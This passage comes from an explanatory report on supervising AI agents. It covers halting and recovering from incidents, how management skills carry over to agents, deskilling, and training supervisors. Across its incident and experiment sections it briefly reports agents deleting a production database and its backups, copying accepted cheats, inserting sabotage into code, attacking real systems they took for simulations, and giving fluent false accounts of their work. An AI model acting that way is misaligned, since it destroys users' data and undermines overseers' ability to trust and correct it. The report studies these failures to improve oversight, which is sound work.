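Stopping an agent abruptly can also do harm. If the billing agent is halfway through correcting a batch of payments, some customers may be left with a refund and others without one. The agent should therefore work in small batches and record each one as it finishes. A pause is often a better first response than a shutdown, provided it also blocks the agent's access. OpenAI now has a monitor that follows the whole run, pauses the session when it flags a possible breach, and lets the user resume after a false alarm.

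Having a backup doesn't always make a step reversible. PocketOS had backups, so deleting a volume might have seemed recoverable to anyone who didn't know where Railway stored them. When OpenAI's agent published its result, the company quickly closed the posting, but other people had already seen it and used the method. For any step that seems reversible, the supervisor should ask where the backup is, whether the same credential could destroy it, and when somebody last restored from it. If other people will see the result, the supervisor should assume the step is irreversible.

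### Recovering after a stop

Once the agent can do no more harm, the supervisor should preserve the evidence before repairing anything. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) identifies the agent's tool use and written reasoning as important sources for finding the cause. The supervisor should copy the trace, the logs of every system the agent touched, its instructions and permissions, and the model version. Restarting the agent or restoring a database may overwrite some of these records. An agent could also tamper with them, though none of the 44 cases in METR's catalogue involved an agent effectively disabling monitoring or erasing evidence from its logs.

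The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence. Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had deleted the volume and published its reply as a confession, but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises caution with details a chatbot reports about itself. Anthropic made a similar mistake in July 2026, when it stated that its models seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. By September, after comparing the models' statements with other evidence, it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed.

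Recovery can take far longer than the damage did. The PocketOS deletion led to a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The company first restored a backup that was three months old. Its customers had no booking records for the people arriving to collect cars, so Crane spent a day helping them reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment provider was still billing them. The missing data was eventually recovered.

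After a fault in the billing agent's work, the supervisor would likewise have to do more than restore the old code. They would have to compare the firm's records with the payment provider's, find every customer charged or refunded by mistake, and correct any messages those customers had received. This is much easier if someone has already listed the outside systems the agent can affect.

Where several agents work together, their shared records need repair as well. In Vaid's experiments, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Replacing the agent may help more. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.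 A supervisor should therefore restart affected agents with a clean record instead of correcting them and letting them continue. Deleting the cheat from the shared record, after saving a copy as evidence, would also make sense, although Vaid hasn't yet tested whether that stops the spread.

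## Which skills carry over from managing people

Supervising AI agents looks similar to managing people, since both involve handing over work and answering for the result. Osmani, in *Your AI coding agents need a manager*, argues that skills such as turning a vague idea into a clear written brief transfer directly to coding agents. Schneier on Security's *AI & Humans* (2026) notes that many of the lessons Anthropic learned from building a team of research agents resemble those in classic management texts. Unlike a manager, however, a supervisor can restart a misbehaving agent with a clean record.

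Employers could simply appoint experienced managers to supervise AI agents if people who manage humans well also supervise agents well. Similar advice for the two jobs doesn't prove this, so researchers have to test it by watching the same people lead both humans and AI.

### Leading human and AI teams

*Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) describes a study in which 249 people each led six teams of humans and six teams of AI agents built on GPT-4o. About half of the leaders started with the AI teams.

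Each team of one leader and three followers had to solve a puzzle, such as identifying a rare fish and the virus infecting it. Each question had five possible answers. Every team member received eight clues, half of them private. Some clues ruled out an answer, while others were irrelevant. Followers could communicate only with the leader, by text, so the leader had to ask for the missing clues, combine them and say how likely each answer was.

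Because the researchers assigned human followers at random, a leader whose teams kept doing better than expected was probably the reason. A leader one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, compared with 10% for a leader one standard deviation below average.

Leaders who did well with people usually did well with AI. The correlation between their two scores was 0.67, or 0.81 after correcting for measurement error. The correction is needed because six puzzles give only a rough measure of ability, and luck in either set of scores lowers the correlation even if both sets depend on exactly the same skill. The standard formula is:

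corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of human-team scores × reliability of AI-team scores)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between leaders. The reported correlations imply that its square root is about 0.83 here.

Some leaders may have done well with both kinds of team just because they typed fast or were good at logic puzzles. The researchers had tested these "hard skills" beforehand. When they controlled for them, the observed correlation between leaders' performance with the two kinds of team was 0.52, and the corrected correlation was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.81).

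The corrected figures are the right ones for judging whether the two jobs draw on the same ability. But an employer choosing supervisors would have only the actual scores, and at a correlation of 0.52, one set of scores accounts for about 27% of the variation in the other.

Good leaders of human teams and good leaders of AI teams all asked more questions, had more back-and-forth exchanges and said "we" and "us" more often. Writing more words made no detectable difference. Leaders who expressed more positive emotion did better with human teams, but with AI teams the association was about half as strong and could be due to chance.

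Together, these habits accounted for only 14% of the variation in leadership scores with people and 8% with AI. The researchers didn't instruct anyone to ask more questions, so it isn't clear that asking more would make a poor leader better.

### What the leadership test leaves out

Weidmann and colleagues wanted to know whether AI followers could replace human ones in a cheaper test of leadership, and were not studying supervision. They therefore gave both kinds of follower much the same instructions and equivalent puzzles, which probably raised the correlation between leaders' results with each. An agent repairing a billing program behaves much less like a human teammate than these followers did.

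The followers were also cooperative, and while some clues were irrelevant, none were false. Leaders had to ask good questions and combine the answers. They didn't have to notice when a follower did a job badly, watch a long run for rare faults, or stop a follower from exceeding its authority.

Skill at gathering information may not help much with those tasks. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted into their work. Even when a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code.

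Long and colleagues' experiment suggests that coordinating agents and correcting them are separate skills. Sixteen people ran several coding agents at once, with and without a tool that helped them plan the work and showed each agent's status. With the tool, they completed an average of 5.7 of six tasks instead of 4.2. They also rated themselves 6.2 out of 7 instead of 3.6 at noticing when an agent had finished or needed them. But their ratings of how well they had redirected the agents rose only from 3.9 to 4.1. The evidence is limited because the group was small and the ratings were self-reported.

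### What good managers do

*How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2025) reports a related experiment that shows which skills matter in managing people. It put 555 participants into teams of one manager and two workers to solve numerical, spatial and analytical problems. A team's overall score was its lowest score on the three types of problem. Only the manager could see the overall score, and had to ask the workers which type was holding the team back. Each manager led four randomly assigned teams.

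The researchers picked half the managers by lottery and the other half because they wanted the job most. Teams whose managers were picked for wanting the job did about 0.1 standard deviations worse than teams whose managers were picked by lottery. The managers who most wanted the job also tended to overestimate their social skills. Similarly, in the leadership test with AI teams, overconfident people were more willing to lead both AI agents and people. Employers may therefore not get the best supervisors by choosing the people most eager to oversee agents.

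The two consistent predictors of good management were economic decision-making, which is skill at allocating limited resources, and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The researchers measured economic decision-making with a game in which people assigned workers to tasks. Personality, age and gender predicted little. Economic decision-making was also the strongest predictor of performance among store managers at a large South American grocery firm, so the result is less likely to be limited to the laboratory.

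The same skill was among the best predictors of success with AI teams. It could plausibly help a supervisor decide which of several agents to check first, since that is also a choice about where to direct limited attention. Neither study tested this.

Good managers in the experiment made about half as many monitoring errors as the others. They also matched workers to suitable tasks and kept them motivated, though matching contributed less than monitoring and motivation. Monitoring here meant noticing which type of problem was falling behind, which is more like spotting a stalled agent than finding a defect in its work. The ability to motivate people has little use with agents, so a manager who starts supervising agents may lose the benefit of one of their most valuable skills.

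### Differences in how well people direct AI

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, had 667 people solve reasoning problems with and without AI. They found that the ability to work with AI was distinct from the ability to solve problems alone, so some people got more out of AI than others who were equally good at the task. People with a better theory of mind, the ability to infer what others know and think, worked better with AI, but theory of mind did not predict how well people did alone.

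This may explain part of the link between leading people and leading AI. Writing a good brief for a new colleague or an agent depends on working out what the reader doesn't know. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), the results even imply that someone with no theory of mind would gain nothing from AI. That estimate is too uncertain to rely on, with an interval from −0.84 to 0.70. The participants also got help with short problems rather than supervising long tasks.

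Experience with people can also mislead. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for AI agents that negotiated as buyers and sellers. The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated directly, and depended heavily on who had written the instructions. The writer's gender and personality helped predict how well an agent did, although the agents had no information about either. Some of these patterns were the reverse of those in negotiations between people, so a company shouldn't assume its best negotiators will write the best instructions.

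### Tool, intern, teammate or expert

Supervisors bring expectations to the job as well as skills. Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), in *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, describe five mental models that people apply to agents:

| Mental model | How the supervisor behaves | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Gives narrow commands and checks each output | The approach stops working as the agent gains autonomy |
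| Intern | Provides context, checks closely and gradually extends the job | Wasting time checking work the agent already does reliably |
| Service provider | Agrees on the result and limits, and leaves the method to the agent | Losing sight of what the agent is doing |
| Teammate | Develops ideas and solves problems with the agent | Assuming that it shares the team's knowledge or responsibility |
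| Expert | Asks for analysis or advice | Failing to question the answer |

Ferrazzi and Smith recommend choosing a model for each task, so that the same agent might be a service provider for a routine purchase and an intern for an unfamiliar one. The advice is sensible, but they work for a consultancy and don't explain how they researched the five models. The early adopters in *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* (2025) used different models, comparing groups of agents to a construction site with its own plumbers and electricians, or to a back office that customers never see.

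People may not treat an agent in the way that suits the task. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025), a study of software engineering, suggests that people tend to treat an agent as a partner or expert when they feel less knowledgeable than it, and as a tool or a junior when they feel more knowledgeable. If this is common, the people least able to check an agent's work are also the most likely to defer to it.

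### Calling an agent an employee

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested how labelling AI as a tool or an employee affects experienced managers. The study gave 813 managers in finance and human resources 20 minutes to review up to five documents with errors in them. The documents were the same for every group, but some managers read that an AI tool had drafted them, others that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had.

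The label made no detectable difference across all the managers, but it did among those whose companies already listed AI agents on an organisation chart. In an initial survey, 23% of managers had reported that their companies did this. In this group, managers who believed an AI employee had written the documents scored about 16% lower on a measure combining the share of errors they caught with the share of their flags that were correct. They also assigned about nine percentage points less of the responsibility for the documents to themselves and eight points more to the AI.

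The same managers were 22 percentage points more likely to ask for someone else to review the documents, from a base of 50%, even though an unnecessary request cost them money. They seem to have treated checking the AI employee's work as partly someone else's job. Greater confidence in the AI employee alone wouldn't explain the extra requests.

If 23% of the 813 people came from companies that put AI on the chart, the finding rests on roughly 190 people, or about 60 for each label. Those companies also chose to put it there, so their managers may differ from others in other ways. The summary in BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors but doesn't mention that the draft paper found no effect across the whole sample. The finding is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't yet establish an effect on managers in general.

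Managers in these companies did not do worse when they believed the author was a human employee, so they weren't just applying their usual habits to AI. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles suggests that managers assume their organisation wouldn't have assigned them a bad AI employee. That assumption is more reasonable for a person who has been through interviews and a trial period. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass describes a company where people respond to errors by an agent called Kevin by asking why Kevin made a mistake. It would be more useful to ask who deployed Kevin and who checked the work.

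By contrast, Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* recommends listing people and agents on one roster, with a defined role for each. The two recommendations are compatible if the roster also names the person responsible for each agent, as Wiles and colleagues suggest. An agent can have a defined job and its own restricted credentials without being called an employee.

### The manager's repertoire

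Some of the techniques managers rely on work only because employees remember what happened, fear blame or show when they are unsure.

Writing a clear brief depends least on these traits, but managers leave a lot out when they write for people. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals to describe the same months-long project to a colleague and to an AI. The descriptions for the AI averaged 346 words, and those for the colleague averaged 175. Participants expected a colleague to work out unstated requirements. One worried that an AI told to "use a database" would choose a powerful system that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would know to pick something simpler.

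Nobody carried out the projects, so the study shows what people believe agents need, not whether the longer briefs work better. Those beliefs may also be out of date, since the participants had the AI models of 2025 in mind. A manager used to writing for colleagues should still check a brief for anything only an insider would know.

Skill at questioning people carries over well for gathering information, but it is less dependable for finding out whether an agent has done something wrong. An employee may hesitate or look uncomfortable when asked about a shortcut, but an agent can give a false account as fluently as a true one. When supervisors ask about an agent's conduct, they should therefore ask for something they can check, such as the log entry showing that a test ran.

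Checking a random sample of work tells a supervisor how often it is faulty, whether a person or an agent did it. With people, the checks can also deter carelessness. Suppose 50 of 1,000 invoices would normally contain an error. A manager who checks 100 at random, and misses nothing in them, will find about five errors. If staff halve their error rate because they know about the checks, the checks prevent 25 errors and catch two or three of the rest. If the checks don't deter an agent, they stop only the five or so errors they catch. These figures are invented, and the effect on real staff might be smaller.

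Escalation rules tell a worker when to bring a decision to someone more senior. Employees often do this without a rule, because they are unsure or don't want to be blamed for a mistake. About half of the participants in Petridis and colleagues' study wrote explicit conditions for when the AI had to check in, partly because they expected it to "steamroll" ahead. These rules can work with agents if they refer to events that software can detect, such as a third failed attempt or a payment above a set amount. A rule to "ask if you're unsure" is weaker, because it depends on the agent recognising its own doubt.

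Skill at explaining what went wrong carries over, but supervisors should use it to improve an agent's instructions as well as to correct the agent directly. An employee who is told once that refunds need a second signature will probably remember it next month. An agent may start its next session with no memory of the conversation, so the supervisor has to add the rule to its standing instructions or, better, build it into the payment system.

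Incentives depend on a worker who cares about the consequences. One manager told Wiles and colleagues that nobody is going to withhold an AI's bonus or give it a poor performance review. An agent might respond to a sentence about rewards or penalties in its instructions, but that is just another instruction, and the supervisor can't rely on it as they could on an employee's wish to keep a job. Participants in a study by Petridis and colleagues saw this as an advantage because they didn't have to motivate or persuade the AI.

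Reputation is a useful shortcut with people because their abilities and habits usually change slowly. A manager who has trusted an accountant for five years has good reason to check their work less. An agent's record is less reliable, because the supplier can replace the model overnight and success at one task may be weak evidence of success at another that looks similar. The supervisor can keep a record for each model version and type of task, but should start a new one when either changes.

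Reading tone is probably the management habit most likely to mislead people who supervise AI agents. Managers learn to look more closely when a usually confident employee sounds hesitant, but an agent's confident tone is weak evidence that it is right. In the leadership test, people who were better at recognising emotions in faces got better results with AI teams, even after the researchers accounted for fluid intelligence. But the AI followers had no faces and communicated by text, so these leaders probably did better because they were good at taking another's perspective, not because they could read the agents' feelings.

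### General judgement or knowledge of the work

An employer may have to choose between a good manager who doesn't know the work and an expert who has never managed anyone. Weidmann and colleagues' leadership test provides some support for each choice. Replacing an average leader with one a standard deviation better raised team performance by about 0.65 standard deviations. The gain was still about 0.55 after accounting for hard skills, so most of the benefit came from something other than being good at puzzles. However, the strongest single predictor of a leader's total contribution was how well they solved similar puzzles alone.

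Anthropic's study of 400,000 real coding sessions measured how often people achieved "verified success", which requires hard evidence such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs achieved it 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Managers had the highest rate of any large occupation, slightly above software engineers. Anthropic suggests that management skills may transfer to directing an agent, but also that managers may be more likely to say when they get what they asked for.

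Knowledge of the particular task mattered more than occupation. Across all sessions with a clear goal, novices reached verified success 15% of the time, while people with at least intermediate expertise did so 28% to 33% of the time. When a session ran into trouble, experts still reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices also gave up on 19% of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

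These figures may exaggerate the value of expertise. Claude rated each person's expertise partly by how precisely they gave directions and what they asked it to verify, both of which are also part of managing people well. The ratings could therefore partly reflect skill at delegating rather than knowledge of the subject. The success measure can also miss silent defects, because work that contains them can pass its tests and satisfy the user.

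The case for expertise is stronger when it comes to finding such defects, since better programmers caught more of them in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. In the billing repair, a good manager might ask the agent to list its assumptions, but it takes someone who understands payments to notice that the list omits how long the provider keeps a reference number.

General judgement therefore seems most valuable for dividing up work, writing briefs and deciding what to check, while expertise seems most valuable for deciding whether the work is right. The reviewer doesn't need to be an outstanding expert, since most of the gain in Anthropic's data came between novice and intermediate. An employer that now gives more weight to judgement in hiring, as Anthropic does, should still require a working knowledge of whatever the person will review, or assign the review to someone who has it.

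The table below rates each technique on this evidence. Only questioning has support from an experiment in which the same people led both humans and AI. The other ratings combine indirect evidence with reasoning about how agents differ from employees.

| Technique | Does it transfer? | Basis and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning to gather information | Measured to transfer | Leaders who did well with human teams did well with AI teams, but the followers were cooperative |
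| Clear briefs | Plausibly | Theory of mind predicts skill at working with AI; the brief must include what a colleague would already know |
| Audits by sample | Plausibly | They estimate the fault rate equally well, but don't make an agent more careful |
| Escalation rules | Plausibly | They need conditions that software can detect, because an agent may not recognise its own doubt |
| Feedback | Plausibly, if written down | An agent may not remember a correction in its next session |
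| Incentives | Fails to transfer | An agent has no pay, career or fear of blame |
| Reputation | Fails in its usual form | A new model or task can make a good record irrelevant |
| Reading tone and hesitation | Fails to transfer | An agent can sound equally sure when it is right and when it is wrong |

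## Training supervisors and keeping their skills

An employer can choose supervisors who know the work, but that knowledge may fade once agents do the work for them. Engineers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. As automation does more of a job, the person overseeing it becomes slower to notice a failure and worse at taking over by hand.

Part of the problem is losing track of what the system is doing. An excellent programmer who hasn't followed the billing agent's run may still need twenty minutes with the trace before they can finish the repair, and a good handover would help. A developer who has written no payment code for two years needs practice rather than a handover, because they may read the whole trace without knowing what to do next.

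In 1983, Bainbridge predicted the loss of skill, but researchers have only recently measured AI's effect on people's skills, and the main studies don't involve agents.

### Doctors before and after AI

The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The clinics used the tool only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with those from days without AI in the three months after.

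The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Working without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI tool arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

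Other things changed at the same time, though. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The clinic with the highest detection rate at the start also had the largest fall, and an unusually high rate tends to come down by chance.

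With the tool switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original 28.4%, though that difference could be chance. The doctors may have lost skill that the tool only partly replaced, but a change in patients or workload could also have lowered the rates with and without the tool.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of this kind of skill loss only in the Polish study. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later Norwegian trial, looked for the same effect and did not find it. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and recorded how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

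| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the tool, but they kept almost none of that gain afterwards, after allowing for differences between the doctors. Their unadjusted average stayed above its starting level in the last phase, but it was raised by the fact that the three doctors with the lowest detection rates at the start did few examinations in that phase. Neither group got detectably worse.

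This is reassuring, but it contradicts the Polish result less directly than it seems to. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points. The trial also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, where any loss might show up first. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary.

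Doctors with an average of 27 years' experience also seem unlikely to forget how to find an adenoma within three months. They may have paid less attention on days without the tool, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on AI could make doctors less motivated and less focused. A refresher course would do little for a doctor who still has the skill but has stopped using it fully.

### Learning the work with AI help

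People who start their careers with AI may never acquire the skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 programmers who had to learn Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks. A randomly chosen half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

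The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz. The other group scored about 15 percentage points higher (4.15 points out of 27). The paper gives this gap as 17%, which doesn't match its point scores. The AI group was not reliably faster, although all of its members finished both tasks and four people in the other group did not.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which is finding out why code goes wrong, and smallest on questions about reading code. People without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them alone, which probably taught them to debug. Supervisors need that skill to review an agent's code, so losing it would be worrying. But the breakdown by question type was exploratory, and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure how much people remembered later.

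Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant:

| How they used it | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code and also explain it | 5 | 68% to 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
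| Had it find or check errors over and over | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

Asking for explanations may protect learning, but the evidence is weak because people chose their own approach, the groups were tiny, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. Shen and Tamkin suspect that an agent would harm learning more than a chat assistant, because the user doesn't have to think about what to ask. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

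In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) found a similar but weaker pattern with logic puzzles. Their 124 participants solved puzzles in three rounds, working alone in the first and last. For the second round, the researchers randomly assigned each person to have no AI hints, optional cheap hints or optional expensive ones. In the final round, the three groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-hint group took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the no-hint group. The cheap-hint group also improved less from the first round to the last, but that difference could easily be chance.

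How much people worked on a puzzle before asking for help predicted their improvement better than how often they asked. People again chose how to behave, so the extra work may not have caused the improvement. Attempting a problem before looking at the agent's answer may still be a simple, useful habit for someone learning a job alongside an agent.

### Does supervising wear down the supervisor?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervisors need attention, critical judgement, knowledge of the subject and a current picture of what the agent is doing. Extended use of AI gives them fewer chances to exercise these abilities. They therefore get worse at supervising the longer they do it, and are least prepared for the rare failures where their intervention matters most.

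Mitchell and colleagues add that the agents may get worse too. Companies use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. If tired supervisors approve whatever sounds fluent, training may reward agents for confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make careful supervision even harder. This could happen without anyone intending it, as long as approvals count as success even when the supervisor hasn't checked the work.

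The argument is coherent, but the evidence for it is indirect. It comes from other kinds of automation, studies of chatbots and essay writing, supervisors' own accounts, and interviews such as those in a paper by Dhanorkar, Passi and colleagues. None of it shows that people catch fewer of an agent's faults after months of supervising than at the start. A researcher could test this by giving supervisors comparable traces with known faults in their first week and again six months later, and giving the same tests to colleagues who had kept working by hand.

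Supervising might improve some skills. A developer who reviews forty repairs a month sees more code than one who writes four, and could get better at spotting faults while getting worse at writing code. That improvement probably depends on whether the developer finds out which faults they missed.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. These are good reasons to measure the effect on skills soon, but they don't establish how large it is. For now, employers should treat loss of skill as a serious possibility, for which the evidence is stronger among people still learning the work than among experts.

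### What training has achieved

There may not be any trials yet that train people to supervise AI agents and then count the faults they catch. Recent experiments on supervising agents, such as those by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, have mostly changed what the supervisor sees. The closest evidence on training comes from older research on automation.

Much of the evidence comes from a laboratory in Berlin, where engineering students ran a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the aid by opening tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but they also had to keep up with two other small tasks.

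In an experiment with 24 trainees, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey let some experience wrong diagnoses from a diagnostic aid during training, and merely told the others that the aid could fail. Those who had experienced wrong diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they were no more watchful when the aid was silent.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey then tried the reverse, training people with an aid that failed to report two of ten faults. After each 20-minute unit, the experimenter told trainees how well they had detected faults. A comparison group was warned that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it, but it worked perfectly throughout their training. In the test, the aid worked correctly nine times and then missed a fault. Of the group whose aid had missed faults in training, 18% overlooked it, compared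 with 80% of the group that had only been warned.

When the aid missed another fault a little later, the figures were 18% and 22%, so the second group had learned about as much from one real miss as the first had from training. The training was still worthwhile, because the first group learned the lesson when a missed fault did no harm. Without training, supervisors in the billing department would learn it only after a customer had paid twice.

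The training didn't appear to reduce the other kind of error. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. An agent's supervisor therefore probably needs practice with both problems the agent doesn't report and false statements in its reports. These figures come from only 23 students, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the failures and the feedback because the trained group got both.

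In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey report a larger experiment with 88 students. All of them had learned to diagnose faults by hand and passed a test, and the researchers warned everyone to check every diagnosis. For half the students, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave a wrong one at the end, 2 of these students (4.5%) followed it, compared with 9 (20.4%) of those who had seen only correct diagnoses until then. With numbers this small, the true benefit could be much smaller or larger.

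The early failure affected what people did for at least the two hours that some of them worked. Those who experienced it opened 97% of the information needed to check each diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others, even after the aid had been right many times in a row. This is more encouraging than Dissanayake and colleagues' hint that programmers stay alert only briefly after a visible failure. Neither study followed people for days or weeks.

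*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review that Manzey co-wrote, nevertheless concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The two Berlin results are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", because some trained students still made errors and training helped only with the kind of failure they had experienced.

General instruction about AI has weaker support. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians who had completed training in AI diagnosed cases with help from a language model. Those who received some deliberately faulty advice did worse than those who received only sound advice. The training evidently didn't protect them fully, but every physician in the trial had taken it, so the result doesn't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. Part of the gap may also come from losing good advice rather than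 following bad advice, and the trial had no group working without AI to test this. The training in Dell'Acqua and colleagues' experiment with consultants was no more successful.

Instruction can help when it is specific. *Check the box!*, a paper on automation bias in hiring, describes a flight simulation in which participants who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system's output did better than a control group. Two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people flying alone. An employer who assigns a second reviewer to each task may therefore gain less than expected if both reviewers start from the same report by the agent.

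Another approach is to hold supervisors accountable. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability in flight simulations in 2000, and *Check the box!* reports that people showed less automation bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But a supervisor whose manager counts only finished tasks has a reason to check less, as may have happened at the firm that doubled its pull requests.

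Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested cognitive forcing, in which the software makes people think before they rely on the AI. For example, a person might have to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, or ask for the AI's answer instead of receiving it automatically. People relied on the AI's wrong answers less than when they were simply shown its answer and an explanation. But they liked the most effective versions least, so supervisors who can choose their own tools may not choose these.

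Cognitive forcing changes the task rather than the person, so there is no reason to assume the benefit lasts once the prompt is gone. It also has to be adapted for agents, because a supervisor can't work out their own version of a fifty-step repair before looking at the agent's. They can instead write down what result a test should give before running it, which takes a minute and serves the same purpose.

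### Why a warning is not enough

Warnings change what people believe, but a supervisor can't identify faulty work just by believing that an agent can fail. A general warning is likely to make someone more suspicious of everything, which in signal detection theory is a change of criterion with no gain in sensitivity.

Suppose a supervisor reviews 1,000 pieces of work, of which 50 are faulty, with the following results (the figures are invented):

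| | Faults caught | Sound work wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 20 of 50 | about 100 of 950 |
| After a warning that raises suspicion | 30 of 50 | about 216 of 950 |
| After practice that improves sensitivity | 30 of 50 | about 101 of 950 |

The warning helps the supervisor find ten more faults, but they also investigate more than twice as many pieces of sound work as before, and a smaller share of their flags are correct. They will probably relax again within weeks, because nearly everything they see will make the warning seem exaggerated.

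People can also believe they should check and still not do it, like the pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire alert. Even those who do check may not take in what they see. Of the 11 students who followed the last wrong diagnosis in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, five had opened all the information they needed to reject it. Four of those five seem to have looked at it with little or no awareness of what it showed. Telling them to check more would not have helped, because they were already checking everything they needed to.

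A good check also depends on knowledge that a general course doesn't provide. A course on AI might teach that agents sometimes misread requirements, but it wouldn't lead a reviewer to test the gym's billing function with a refund, which was the only way to expose the fault. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that people need help recognising when their evidence can't support the conclusion they are about to draw. People can learn to recognise this more easily from ten examples than from a principle.

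Practice with feedback on one's own misses looks more promising, mainly because ordinary work provides so little of it. A supervisor who rejects a sound repair hears about it the same day, but one who approves a silent defect may not find out for months, if ever. Supervisors therefore learn more about their false alarms than their misses, which pushes them towards approving. They can't correct for this by checking more carefully when they feel unsure, because confidence is a poor guide to missed defects. Training exercises with known faults are one of the few ways for supervisors to learn what they missed while they still remember why.

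There is little direct evidence for this with agents. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers caught more silent defects after learning their first results, but every participant got this feedback, so the improvement could have come from practice or from realising that the tasks contained traps.

### A training programme

These results support a four-part programme, though no trial has tested it as a whole. The table shows how each part might work for the people who supervise the billing agent.

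| Part | Example | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Domain practice without AI | Each month, a developer diagnoses and repairs one payment fault by hand | Analogy with pilots, and experiments on people learning new tasks |
| Review of traces with known faults | Each month, the developer reviews six finished tasks and learns at once what they missed | Trials with other automation, and one uncontrolled improvement with coding agents |
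| Drills in stopping and taking over | Twice a year, a colleague orders a stop without warning and the developer finishes the job | Analogy with emergency drills in other industries |
| Spaced repetition | The exercises return at growing intervals, and sooner after a poor result or a new model | General research on memory, with no test on supervisors |

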